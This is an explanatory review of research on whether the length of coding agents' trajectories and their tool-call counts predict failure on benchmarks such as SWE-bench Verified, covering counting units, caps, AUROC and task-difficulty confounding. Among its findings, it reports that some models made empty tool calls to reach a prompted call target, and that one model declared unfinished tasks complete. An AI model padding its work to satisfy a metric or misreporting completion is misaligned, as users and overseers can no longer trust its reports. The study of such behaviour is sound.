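# Trajectory length and tool-call counts as predictors of coding-agent failure

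## What does a coding agent's log record, and how is its length counted?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a code repository by issuing commands, reading their output and editing files until it submits a patch. Programmers use these agents for everyday work, and researchers test them on benchmarks built from real bug reports, where hidden tests determine whether the patch works. Every attempt leaves a log. Researchers study these logs because a pass or fail result doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. Length is the easiest property of a log to measure. In most published data, failed attempts are longer than successful ones, so length could be an easily measured warning sign. Whether it is depends first on what exactly researchers counted, and then on how much of the link comes from harder tasks and weaker models.

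### The cycle and the log

A language model cannot open a file or run a test by itself. A program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, controls how much of the history the model sees again, and ends the run if it goes on too long. SWE-agent and OpenHands are two much-studied scaffolds. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) describe the basic cycle in *SWE-agent*. At each turn, the model writes a thought (a few words of reasoning) and a command, the scaffold runs the command, and the output is added to the text that the model reads before its next turn. The cycle repeats until the model submits its patch.

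A run is one agent's attempt at one task, and its trajectory is the full log of that run. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) represent a trajectory as a list of triples, each containing a thought, an action and its result. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both products log the user's messages, each tool call with its arguments, each output, a timestamp for every event and the token usage of every model call. Both encrypt the reasoning text, so an outsider can see that the model reasoned but cannot read what it wrote.

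### One short run, counted several ways

In the invented run below, a coding agent is asked to repair a date parser that crashes on an empty string. The last column shows how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the model reads at each turn, assuming the opening prompt has 2,000 tokens and the model writes 100 per turn.

| Turn | Thought | Action | Result | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
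| 1 | Find the parser | Search for its name | Three matching files | 2,000 |
| 2 | Read all three | Open the parser; open the form that calls it; open the tests | Contents of three files | 2,300 |
| 3 | An empty string needs a guard | Edit, with the line number missing | Scaffold rejects the call | 8,400 |
| 4 | (none) | Same edit, line number included | File updated | 8,600 |
| 5 | Check the fix | Run the date tests | All pass | 9,000 |
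| 6 | Finished | Submit | (run ends) | 9,500 |

Bouzenia and Pradel define length as the number of iterations, meaning triples. This gives 6 for the run if the three file reads in turn 2 count as a single action. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, count each thought, action and result as a separate step, partly to keep the detail and partly because neighbouring events in a log may be unrelated. The run then has 5 thoughts, 8 actions and 7 results, for a total of 20 steps. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, count individual tool calls, including malformed ones like the edit in turn 3 but excluding the final submission, which gives 7. Zhu and colleagues count each model call, together with any tool calls it produces, as one step, which again gives 6.

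The model reads 39,800 tokens over the six turns and writes 600, although the whole log contains only 9,600 tokens of distinct text, because it rereads the entire history at every turn. Bouzenia and Pradel's measure of token use includes this rereading, since it sums tokens(tᵢ) + tokens(aᵢ) + tokens(inputᵢ) over all iterations, and inputᵢ is the whole prompt at iteration i. If the prompt starts at c tokens and each turn adds k, a run of n turns reads nc + k·n(n − 1)/2 tokens. The second term grows with the square of n, a point also made in *SWE-bench Verified*, the research institute Epoch AI's page on how it runs that benchmark. Doubling the number of turns can therefore nearly quadruple the tokens read, depending on the scaffold. The original SWE-agent slows the growth by shrinking every output older than the last five to a single line.

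A run's cost in money also depends on the provider's prices. Providers charge roughly a tenth of the normal rate for text cached from the previous turn. At made-up prices of $5 per million new tokens, $0.50 per million tokens reread from the cache and $25 per million written, the invented run costs about 8 cents, or 21 cents without the cache discount. Zhu and colleagues estimate that, even at the discounted rate, rereading accounted for 59.5% of the cost of their developers' sessions, compared with 11.2% for everything the models wrote.

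### Why two studies' counts do not compare

The choice of unit alone can more than double the reported length of a run. Bouzenia and Pradel report an average of 29 iterations for OpenHands on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks. For the same agent and benchmark, Majgaonkar and colleagues report 61 steps for successful runs and 80 for failed ones. Most of the gap comes from their counting up to three events per iteration.

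Dividing by three does not fix this, because agents differ in how many tool calls they make per model call. From the totals that Zhu and colleagues give, the ratio was about 1.01 for Claude Code and 1.34 for Codex. A single tool call may also contain one small command or a whole script. Badertdinov and Golubev ran several models on the same 110 tasks under the same generic scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made 72.1% of its recognised edits through inline Python scripts, averaged 12.8 tool calls per run, while Claude Opus 5 averaged 47.6, so a run of 40 calls would be very long for GPT-5.6 Sol but fairly short for Claude Opus 5. The count also depends on settings. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code averaged 31.3 calls at the lowest reasoning effort and 54.4 at the highest.

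Differences between whole systems are just as large. On SWE-bench Verified, Majgaonkar and colleagues found that SWE-agent's successful runs averaged 152 steps, while OpenHands' failed runs averaged 99. The two scaffolds ran different models, which may explain part of the difference. A rule fitted to OpenHands, such as one that predicts failure after 120 steps, would wrongly predict failure for a successful SWE-agent run of average length.

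Turns and tokens also can't be freely converted into each other. Models split text into tokens differently, so their token counts aren't directly comparable, as Yang and colleagues warn. Even within a single sample, the two measures can give opposite results. Among the 40 OpenHands runs that Bouzenia and Pradel examined, the failed runs took more iterations, but the successful ones used more input tokens. The sample had only about ten successes, so it is weak evidence about which outcome generally uses more tokens. It is still a good reason to check which measure is meant when failures are described as "longer".

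All of these counts also leave out the content of the steps. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares two SWE-agent runs on the same task, a one-line fix in the Django web framework. Claude 4 Sonnet solved it in 37 actions with one edit, while GPT-4 took 36 actions, produced 28 syntax errors and failed.

### Caps

Every scaffold ends a run at some limit, called the cap, which may be set in iterations, dollars or tokens. Bouzenia and Pradel report caps of 100 iterations for OpenHands and 40 for RepairAgent, an agent that fixes Java bugs. Yang and colleagues capped SWE-agent at $4 per task, and when a run reached the cap, SWE-agent submitted whatever edits existed. Epoch AI allows 2 million new tokens and 20 million reread ones, and forces the model to submit on the first turn after it exceeds either limit.

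A log records the number of turns a run would have lasted or the cap on turns, whichever is smaller. Statisticians call this censoring, and it makes recorded length an underestimate for the runs that were making no progress. RepairAgent is the clearest case. Its failed runs averaged 40 iterations, which is the cap, so practically all of them must have reached it. Its successful runs averaged 22, so the true gap is at least 18 iterations, but how much larger is unknown. In the data of Majgaonkar and colleagues, the longest OpenHands runs, both successful and failed, all stop at 295 to 297 steps, which looks very much like a cap of 100 iterations at about three steps each.

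Censoring, where the budget cuts a run short, mainly affects failed runs. Yang and colleagues report that 93.0% of SWE-agent's resolved runs ended before the budget ran out, against 69.0% of all runs. The agent resolved 12.47% of its tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, so these figures imply that about a third of failed runs used the full budget, compared with 7% of resolved ones.

A tight cap also has an opposite effect, which is to add long failures to the data. With a cap of 40 turns, a run that would have found the fix at turn 45 is recorded as a failure of length 40. Generous caps reduce both distortions, and Epoch AI has seen models reach its limits only in pathological cases, such as an agent stuck in a loop.

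### What counts as resolved

Most of the evidence on trajectory length is based on outcomes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and discarded those with visible faults. Each task pairs a bug report with tests connected to the human developers' fix. Some tests fail before the agent's patch and must pass after it, while the rest already pass and must keep passing. The agent does not see the tests. A run counts as resolved if its final patch passes every test, and as failed otherwise.

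The label can be wrong for both failed and successful runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of those tasks had flawed tests or descriptions, so some "failed" runs contain a correct patch. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that repository maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

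There are also few failures to study. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an archived leaderboard, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% as of September 1, 2026. That leaves about 15 failed tasks out of 500, too few for much comparison, so studies of failed runs on this benchmark rely on older and weaker models.

### A statistic that survives the change of units

Rankings can often be compared across units, although averages cannot. One method is to pair every failed run with every successful run and find the share of pairs in which the failed run has the higher score, counting a tie as half. The score can be a length in any unit, a count of repeated commands, or a program's estimate of the risk of failure. For example, if three failed runs lasted 40, 40 and 25 turns and three successful ones lasted 30, 22 and 12, the failed run is longer in eight of the nine pairs, all except 25 against 30, so the share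 is 8/9, or 0.89. A score unrelated to the outcome would give about 0.5.

This share has several names in the literature. One is concordance, the proportion of pairs that a score puts in the right order. When the outcome is yes or no, concordance includes only pairs of one failed and one successful run, so it equals this share.

Another is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of pairs, each made up of one failed and one successful run, in which the failed run ranks higher. To draw the curve, we predict failure for every run above a cutoff and lower the cutoff from the top, one run at a time. At each step, we plot the share of failed runs caught against the share of successful runs wrongly flagged. With F failed and S successful runs, the curve moves up by 1/F each time the cutoff passes a failed run and right by 1/S each time it passes a successful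 one. Each move to the right adds a strip to the area, 1/S wide and as high as the share of failed runs that outrank that successful run. The total area is therefore the number of pairs in which the failed run ranks higher, divided by F × S. In the example, the strips are each 1/3 wide and 2/3, 1 and 1 high, so the area is 8/9.

Mehtiyev and Assunção use Cliff's delta, which is the share of pairs in which the failed run scores higher minus the share in which it scores lower. If p is the first share and there are no ties, delta is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The formula also holds with ties if each counts as half a pair toward p. In the example, delta is 8/9 − 1/9, or 0.78. Adding one to delta and halving the result gives p, so a delta of 0.43 means the failed run scores higher in about 72% of pairs, and a delta of −0.43 means it scores higher in about 28%.

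Tripling every length leaves the share unchanged, so it is easier to compare across studies than an average. It is also fairly robust to caps, because a run cut off at 40 turns still ranks above every run that ended sooner, though the cut-off runs tie with one another. However, the share doesn't measure how much longer one run is than another, and it depends heavily on which runs are paired. If hard tasks produce both long runs and failures, pairing a failure on a hard task with a success on an easy one will give a high share even where length has no connection with failure on any single task.

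## Are failed runs longer than successful ones?

In nearly every coding agent that researchers have examined, failed runs are longer on average than successful ones, by anywhere from 13% to more than 100%. But the lengths overlap heavily. For a typical agent, a randomly chosen successful run is longer than a randomly chosen failed one about 30% of the time.

This evidence comes from comparing an agent's failed runs with its successful ones, pooled across many tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of the gap.

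### The first measurements

Yang and colleagues reported in 2024 that failed runs were longer, under the heading "Agents succeed quickly and fail slowly". SWE-agent, using GPT-4 Turbo, resolved 286 of the 2,294 tasks in the original SWE-bench. The resolved runs had a median of 12 steps, each consisting of one thought and one command, and a median cost of $1.21. The failed runs averaged 21 steps and $2.52.

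Those figures overstate the difference, because the first pair are medians and the second pair are means. A few very long runs can raise a mean a lot but barely change a median. The paper's appendix gives a mean of 14.7 steps for resolved runs, so the mean for failed runs was about 43% higher, not 75%.

The $4 cap also affects the comparison, since nobody knows how long the failed runs that reached it would have lasted. The agent resolved the task in 266 (17%) of the 1,589 runs it chose to submit, but in only 20 (3%) of the 678 that ended at the cap. With Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, about 62% of the failed runs ended at the cap, so their average length mostly reflects the budget.

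The gap can be wider in resources used than in steps, because the agent rereads a longer history on each extra turn. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, cites an earlier study, SWE-Effi, in which failed attempts used up to four times the resources of successful ones.

Whether failed runs are longer depends on the agent. Bouzenia and Pradel examined 120 runs, 40 from each of three agents, with about ten successes per agent. RepairAgent's failed runs were much longer than its successful ones (40 iterations versus 22). OpenHands had a smaller gap, and some of its failed runs reached its iteration cap. AutoCodeRover, a simpler agent that fixes reported bugs, averaged six iterations, with little difference between successful and failed runs. Its failed runs varied more in length, often because the scaffold could not parse the model's reply.

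The difference probably comes from how each agent works. RepairAgent and OpenHands test their fixes and try again when a test fails. AutoCodeRover searches the code, writes a patch and stops without running any tests, so a wrong patch adds no steps. Ten successes per agent are too few to measure the gaps precisely, but the contrast suggests that failure lengthens a run mainly when the agent can detect that its patch is wrong and has steps left to try again.

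### Six comparisons with one method

Majgaonkar and colleagues compared far more runs, using OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus, each on both SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. Prometheus builds a map of how a repository's files and functions connect. The table gives mean steps, with standard deviations in brackets. Each thought, action and result counts as a separate step.

| Agent and benchmark | Successful runs | Failed runs | Gap |
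|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Lite | 61 (47) | 80 (61) | 31.0% |
| SWE-agent, Lite | 158 (55) | 178 (58) | 12.6% |
| Prometheus, Lite | 87 (35) | 136 (101) | 56.6% |
| OpenHands, Verified | 54 (40) | 99 (81) | 82.5% |
| SWE-agent, Verified | 152 (56) | 180 (59) | 18.5% |
| Prometheus, Verified | 147 (74) | 221 (134) | 50.7% |

Failed runs are longer in all six rows, but the percentages exaggerate the differences between agents. On Lite, failed runs were about 19 steps longer than successful ones for OpenHands and 20 steps longer for SWE-agent. That is a 31.0% gap for OpenHands but only 12.6% for SWE-agent, because SWE-agent's runs are much longer overall. On Verified, the percentage gap for OpenHands is more than four times that for SWE-agent. In standard deviations of run length, however, the gaps are about 0.7 for OpenHands and Prometheus and 0.5 for SWE-agent.

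Majgaonkar and colleagues inferred two kinds of failure from the standard deviations. Some failed runs end fairly quickly, near the median length, while others run long and behave unpredictably. Prometheus fits this pattern best. On Verified, its failed runs lasted from 11 to 715 steps, and its successful ones from 28 to 546.

This is a reasonable guess, but a large standard deviation doesn't establish it, because a single group with a long tail would also produce one. Showing that there are two groups would require finding two clusters in the run lengths. SWE-agent doesn't fit the description well either, since its failed runs vary only slightly more in length than its successful ones, and its longest run on each benchmark was a success.

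### Nineteen agents on the same 500 tasks

Mehtiyev and Assunção made the largest comparison, analysing 9,374 runs on SWE-bench Verified by 19 agents, which combine eight scaffolds with 14 models. They compared the number of steps in failed and successful runs separately for each agent. This avoids comparing a weak model's failures with a strong model's successes, but the failed and successful runs still involve different tasks.

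Failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14.0% to 111.9% on average. A rank-based significance test gave p < 0.001 for every agent, so chance is a poor explanation. With several hundred runs per agent, however, even a small difference can pass that test, so Cliff's delta is more useful for judging how far the two groups overlap. It ranged from 0.173 to 0.567, which means that the failed run is longer in 59% to 78% of pairs. These seven agents cover the range:

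| Scaffold and model | Tasks resolved | Failed runs longer by | Cliff's delta | Pairs in which the failed run is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, LM-32B | 40.2% | 111.9% | 0.567 | 78% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus | 15.1% | 20.4% | 0.506 | 75% |
| Sonar, Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 30.5% | 0.434 | 72% |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.0% | 82.2% | 0.393 | 70% |
| CodeSweep, Kimi K2 | 53.4% | 89.2% | 0.383 | 69% |
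| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 71.8% | 14.0% | 0.234 | 62% |
| Skywork, Qwen-32B | 38.1% | 18.9% | 0.173 | 59% |

The median delta across the 19 agents is 0.388, which means the failed run is longer in about 69% of pairs. That is also the AUROC for a typical agent if we rank its runs by risk of failure using only their final length. It is well above the 50% expected by chance, but the ranking would still put about three in ten pairs in the wrong order, even though final length is known only after a run ends.

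The average gap is a poor guide to this overlap. CodeSweep's failed runs are 89.2% longer on average, but a failed run is longer than a successful one in only 69% of pairs, so a minority of very long failures probably accounts for much of the gap. For SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus, the gap is only 20.4%, but the failed run is longer in 75% of pairs. The cap may explain this. If many failed runs stop at the same limit, their average can't rise much, but they are still longer than most successful runs.

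This study doesn't independently confirm the results of Majgaonkar and colleagues. Both studies used the public archive of SWE-bench submissions, and in both, OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 265 Verified tasks and SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet resolved 333. These are almost certainly the same runs, which would explain why the gaps nearly match (82.5% and 82.2% for OpenHands, 18.5% and 17.5% for SWE-agent) even though the studies counted steps differently.

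Each agent also attempted each task only once, so there is no way to tell whether a failure was bad luck or would happen every time. Three of the agents have only 443 to 499 runs because of timeouts and infrastructure failures. If timeouts mostly affected long runs, some of the longest ones are missing.

### What weakens the comparison

Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest that taking many small steps makes SWE-agent's failures less drastic than those of OpenHands. *Inside the Scaffold* objects that studies like theirs gave different models to different agents, so the effect of the scaffold can't be separated from that of the model. On Verified, SWE-agent ran Claude 4 Sonnet, while OpenHands ran the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

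The data of Mehtiyev and Assunção allow a fairer check, because several scaffolds ran the same model. With Claude 4 Sonnet, failed runs were 16.0% longer in OpenHands, 17.5% longer in SWE-agent and 19.9% longer in a scaffold from EPAM-AI, so the large difference between OpenHands and SWE-agent disappears. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it remains, at 82.2% for OpenHands and 35.2% for SWE-agent, so the scaffold may matter more for weaker models. A gap measured for one combination of model and scaffold is a poor guide to the gap for another. Within OpenHands alone, the gap ranged from 14.0% to 82.2% depending on the model.

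Successful runs also include work that the agent did after solving the task. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) tested every distinct patch that agents produced in runs with five models and two scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified and a multilingual version of the benchmark, the steps after the first correct patch made up a median of 35–37% of a successful run for Qwen3-Coder and 54–60% for Laguna-XS.2. At Qwen3-Coder's rate, a successful run of 50 steps would have had a working patch by about step 32. The typical failed run is therefore longer than a successful one by a much wider margin when the successful run is counted only up to its first correct patch.

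The extra work occasionally does harm. Cim and colleagues found that the agent later undid its correct patch in 1–8% of cases. Some long failed runs would therefore have succeeded if the agent had stopped earlier.

Prompts also affect length. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that gives Claude models a target such as "make 50+ tool calls" to encourage them to check their assumptions against the code. Under the same prompt, Gemini and Grok models often made empty tool calls until they reached the target. An instruction like this would lengthen quick runs the most. If most quick runs succeed, it would narrow the length gap between successful and failed runs without changing how the agent fails.

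Finally, some failures are short. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes agents that give up before gathering enough evidence from agents that keep working after they have evidence that they need outside help. Because giving up early lowers the average length of failed runs and continuing too long raises it, two agents with the same average gap between failed and successful runs may fail in very different ways. An agent whose failures were mostly early exits could have no gap at all.

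### Harder tasks and newer models

The four studies that compared the lengths of failed and successful runs all used models from before 2026. Evidence on newer models is thinner and comes mostly from other kinds of task, but it also shows that failed runs are longer. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Max, a model from Alibaba, on about 3,000 tasks involving scientific software. The model solved only 27.9% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. In the single-attempt evaluation, successful runs ended at a median of 58 turns, while failures that the study attributed to the model ended at a median of 85, 47% longer. Because these are medians, a few extreme runs can't explain the gap. The types of software with longer runs also tended to have lower pass rates (a correlation of −0.647), which suggests that task difficulty contributes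 to the gap.

*ReCast* (2026) reports a similar gap in a collection of runs by general-purpose agents, not specifically coding agents. Failed runs by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 2026 model, averaged 21.6 steps, 38% more than the 15.7 for successful ones. For the much older GPT-4o, failed runs were 73% longer.

Training can make runs considerably longer or shorter. In *SWE-Master* (2026), two versions of a coding agent both resolved fewer tasks as the number of turns rose, which the paper attributes to harder tasks. One version was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Its runs clustered at 120 to 140 turns, close to its cap, while the other version tended to submit earlier.

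*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved its model's scores while reducing the median run from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE, a set of 113 coding tasks, and from 102 to 78 on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 3. These medians cover successful and failed runs together. If successes are shorter than failures, solving more tasks would shorten the median run even if run lengths within each group stayed the same.

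A failed run on a hard benchmark can still make progress. In the same paper, the model failed 83 of the DeepSWE tasks before the training, but the median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the requested change. Many of these failures were nearly complete solutions, so some of their steps probably went into useful work.

Turn limits distort the measured lengths more for some models than for others. In *Endless Terminals* (2026), a small model with a limit of 64 turns ran out of turns on 26% of the tasks it never solved. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in professional engineering software, records how zero-scoring runs by newer models ended. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the turn limit in 133 of 224 such runs (59%), so it is unknown how long most of its failures would have lasted without the limit. Claude Opus 5 reached it in 32 of 167 (19%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 of 186 (13%). In its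 other 162 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on its own and declared the task complete.

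## Are failed runs still longer when the task is the same?

Differences in task difficulty can make failed runs much longer on average than successful ones, even when length is unrelated to outcome on any single task. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task and a hard task 100 times each. Every run on the easy task takes 20 steps, and 90 of them succeed. Every run on the hard task takes 60 steps, and 10 succeed. Length can't predict which runs fail within either task, because all runs of the same task are equally long. But across both tasks, the successes average (90 × 20 + 10 × 60)/100 = 24 steps, while the failures average (10 × 20 + 90 × 60)/100 = 56.

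Comparing pairs of runs gives the same false impression. Pairing each of the 100 failures with each of the 100 successes gives 10,000 pairs. In 8,100 of them, the failure is on the hard task and the success is on the easy one, so the failed run is longer. In 100, the tasks are reversed and the failed run is shorter. In the other 1,800, both runs are on the same task and are equally long. If each tie counts as half, the failed run is longer in 90% of pairs, a higher share than for any of the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção compared. Among pairs from the same task, the share is 50%.

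Real tasks can differ this much. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) mentions two Django tasks where an agent solved one in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. Pairs from a single task are also much rarer in real data than the 18% in the example, because each added task brings far more pairs across tasks than within it. In the paper's main collections of runs, at most 0.07% of pairs came from the same model working on the same task. A pooled comparison is therefore almost entirely between different tasks.

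### Do harder tasks take longer?

The example assumes that hard tasks lengthen runs. To check this, Mehtiyev and Assunção ranked tasks by the share of agents that solved them. All 19 agents tended to take more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, with rank correlations between −0.13 and −0.57. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and −1 would mean that runs always got longer as the share of agents solving a task fell.

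This check is partly circular. A task counts as hard because many runs on it failed, so if failing itself makes a run longer, hard tasks will have longer runs for that reason alone. Human engineers' estimates of how long a task would take avoid this problem because they don't depend on the agents' results. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared such estimates with the token use of eight models, each run in OpenHands four times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Tasks with longer estimates tended to use more tokens, but the rank correlation was only 0.32, and 6.7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

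Human estimates are a rough guide to what a model finds hard, so the true link may be stronger. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that none of their agents solved, even though human annotators had estimated that each would take under an hour and each official fix changes at most ten lines of one file. In ten of these tasks, the best agents misjudged where or how broadly to make the fix, typically by patching the code where the symptom appeared instead of the code that caused it.

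Models also differ in how much extra work they do on hard tasks. Bai and colleagues compared 230 tasks that all eight models solved with 100 that all eight failed. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million extra tokens per run on the failed tasks, while Kimi K2 used about two million extra. Mehtiyev and Assunção's figures for OpenHands fit this pattern: failed runs were 14.0% longer with GPT-5 and 27.6% longer with Kimi K2. A large pooled gap may therefore mean only that a model does much more work on hard tasks. Bai and colleagues suspect that models cannot reliably recognise an unsolvable task and stop. But their comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of failing, because neither group mixes solved and failed tasks.

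### The same task, attempted by different agents

Mehtiyev and Assunção also compared failed and resolved runs on the same task. Of the 500 tasks, 29 were solved by every agent and 55 by none, which left 416 with both outcomes. For each of these, they calculated the mean length of resolved runs and of failed runs. Averaged across tasks, resolved runs took 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, the reverse of the pooled result. Resolved runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks (63%), and a test on the paired differences gave p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁹.

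They conclude that task difficulty confounds the usual link between length and failure, and it clearly does. But each agent ran each task only once, so every comparison sets one agent's success against another agent's failure. The agents that solve a task others fail are mostly the stronger ones, and the agents in this collection varied enormously in ability. The reversal therefore doesn't show that working longer helps an agent succeed, or even that any agent's successful runs are longer than its failed ones on the same task.

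If stronger agents also tend to work longer, resolved runs will come out longer for that reason alone. These invented figures for two models on one task show how:

| | Solved | Mean steps when solved | Mean steps when failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, 10 runs | 8 | 48 | 58 |
| Weak model, 10 runs | 2 | 28 | 35 |
| Both models, 20 runs | 10 | 44.0 | 39.6 |

Each model's failed runs are more than 20% longer than its successful ones. But most of the successes come from the strong model, which works longer on everything, and most of the failures come from the weak one. The combined averages equal the ones Mehtiyev and Assunção report, so their result is compatible with failed runs being longer for every agent on every task.

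Models differ so much in trajectory length that comparing runs from different models can mislead, even on the same task. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), four models attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, five times each, in a scaffold that offered only shell commands. GPT-5 averaged 10.5 steps, Llama 27.9, Claude 53.3 and Gemini 81.8. On ten of the tasks, Claude resolved 58%, GPT-5 32% and Llama 4%. If we paired Claude's successes with GPT-5's failures on the same task, the successful run would usually be about 40 steps longer, but almost none of that difference would be due to how either attempt went.

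In the same figures, GPT-5 solved far more of the ten tasks than Llama in far fewer steps, so stronger models don't always work longer. Whether stronger agents have longer or shorter runs depends on which agents are compared. Among the 19 agents Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, the more successful ones tended to read more before their first edit and to spend a larger share of their steps on testing, and both habits would lengthen their runs. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit at about step 9, while one running the much older Claude 3 Opus began editing at once.

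Caps may have contributed to the reversal by ending the weakest agents' failed runs early, as SWE-agent's budget cap did for Claude 3 Opus on the original SWE-bench.

A regression with one term for each agent and one for each task could adjust for both, even with a single run per agent-task pair. It would normally assume that a hard task lengthens every agent's runs by the same amount or proportion. The token figures for GPT-5 and Kimi K2 suggest that this assumption is poor.

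### Four ways to compare

The comparisons so far hold different things fixed, so a gap in length could mean different things in each. In the table, "agent" means a particular model in a particular scaffold.

| Held fixed | Each failed run is compared with | What a gap could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Successful runs by any agent on any task | Task difficulty, the model, the scaffold, or how the attempt went |
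| Agent | The same agent's successes on other tasks | Task difficulty, or how the attempt went |
| Task | Other agents' successes on the same task | The model, the scaffold, or how the attempt went |
| Agent and task | The same agent's successes on the same task | How the attempt went |

With nothing fixed, almost any result is possible. In the data of Majgaonkar and colleagues, for example, SWE-agent's successes were longer than OpenHands' failures.

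Only the last design holds both the agent and the task fixed, so it can show whether the agent's failed attempts tend to be longer than its successful ones. It can't establish that length causes failure, since an early mistake about where the bug is could both lengthen a run and make it fail.

This design needs repeated runs, and it can use only tasks on which the agent both succeeded and failed. If an agent solves a task with probability q, the chance of seeing both outcomes in r attempts is 1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ. For a task it solves 90% of the time, this chance is 27% with three attempts and 57% with eight. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific code, 28.0% of model–task combinations had both outcomes within three attempts. The design also excludes tasks that the agent always fails, which may account for many of its longest runs.

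### Repeated attempts by one agent

Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), a public dataset, allows this comparison because the same agent attempted each task four or eight times, depending on which of three collections the task came from. The company produced the dataset's 258,134 runs on 51,201 tasks as training data for other models. The agent was Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B model running in OpenHands, with a cap of 100 steps. It solved the task in 155,144 runs. The dataset is sometimes said to contain 413,278 runs, but that total counts the successes twice because the release also includes them as a separate, filtered set.

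When Together AI pooled the tasks within each collection, failed runs were longer than successful ones, as usual. They were 18% longer for R2E-Gym, 26% for SWE-smith and 28% for SWE-rebench, where failed runs averaged 72.0 steps and successful ones 56.2. All the runs used the same model and scaffold, so neither can explain these gaps, but they can be explained by differences in task difficulty.

A blog analysis from March 2026 tested how much of the difference in length task difficulty explains. It used the SWE-rebench part of the dataset, in which 3,381 of the 9,764 tasks had both failed and successful runs. The analysis first paired failed and successful runs from different tasks at random, and the failed run contained more shell commands in 70% of pairs. Mehtiyev and Assunção's data imply a similar figure for step counts, 69% for a typical agent. When the analysis paired failed runs only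 with successful runs on the same task, the failed run contained more shell commands in 53% of pairs.

Chance would give 50%, so the excess over chance shrank from 20 percentage points to 3. By this measure, differences between tasks accounted for about 85% of the link between length and failure.

The remaining 3 points are probably real. Even if we count each of the 3,381 tasks as one pair, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so random variation would seldom produce a share of 53%. The post treats anything below 55% as too weak to count, which is reasonable for finding useful warning signs but doesn't rule out an effect. Some of the 3 points could come from the 100-step cap, because a slow attempt cut off at the cap counts as a long failure.

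The result is a limited measure of total length because it covers only shell commands. The agent could also edit files, record its thoughts and declare the task finished, and it may have made many more edits in failed runs without running more commands. It is also unclear from the post whether the count covers the whole run or only the first 30%, the portion used for most of the post's other tests.

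A share near 50% can also occur when failed runs tend to be either much shorter or much longer than successful ones. If successful runs all took 50 steps, while half the failed runs took 20 and the other half took 90, the failed run would be longer in exactly half the pairs. Length would still identify every failure, because only failed runs would take 20 or 90 steps. This could happen in practice, since agents fail both by giving up early and by going on too long.

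Bai and colleagues provide some evidence by ranking each model's four runs on a task from fewest tokens to most and comparing the success rate at each rank. The success rate rose slightly from the first rank to the second and then levelled off, whereas it would have fallen with token use if failed runs were usually longer. They describe a decline at the highest token use in their introduction, but report only a plateau in their results section.

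When a model ran the same task more than once, its highest token count was on average about twice its lowest. Token use grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so this implies about 40% more turns. The variation had little effect on the average success rate.

The averages probably understate any effect on tasks where the outcome was uncertain. All eight models solved 230 of the 500 tasks, and all eight failed another 100. When all four of a model's runs on a task have the same outcome, ranking them by length can't reveal a difference in success rate. A moderate effect on the remaining tasks would therefore look small across all 500. But including tasks with no difference can't reverse the direction of an effect, so the slightly lower success rate of the cheapest runs is evidence against a rule that shorter attempts are better. Some of those runs may have ended before the agent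 had tested its patch properly.

### How much remains, and for which agents

The link between length and failure also looks weak in a second dataset of Qwen3-Coder-480B runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed 67,074 runs in a slightly newer version of OpenHands and tested EarlyEval, a program that predicts failure from features of a run. Even at the end of a run, its AUROC stayed below 0.58 when they compared attempts at the same task, although it reached 0.77 when they pooled tasks. A predictor trained on many tasks may learn mostly about difficulty, so length might predict failure better than 0.58 suggests. Still, a strong effect of length should have raised the score further.

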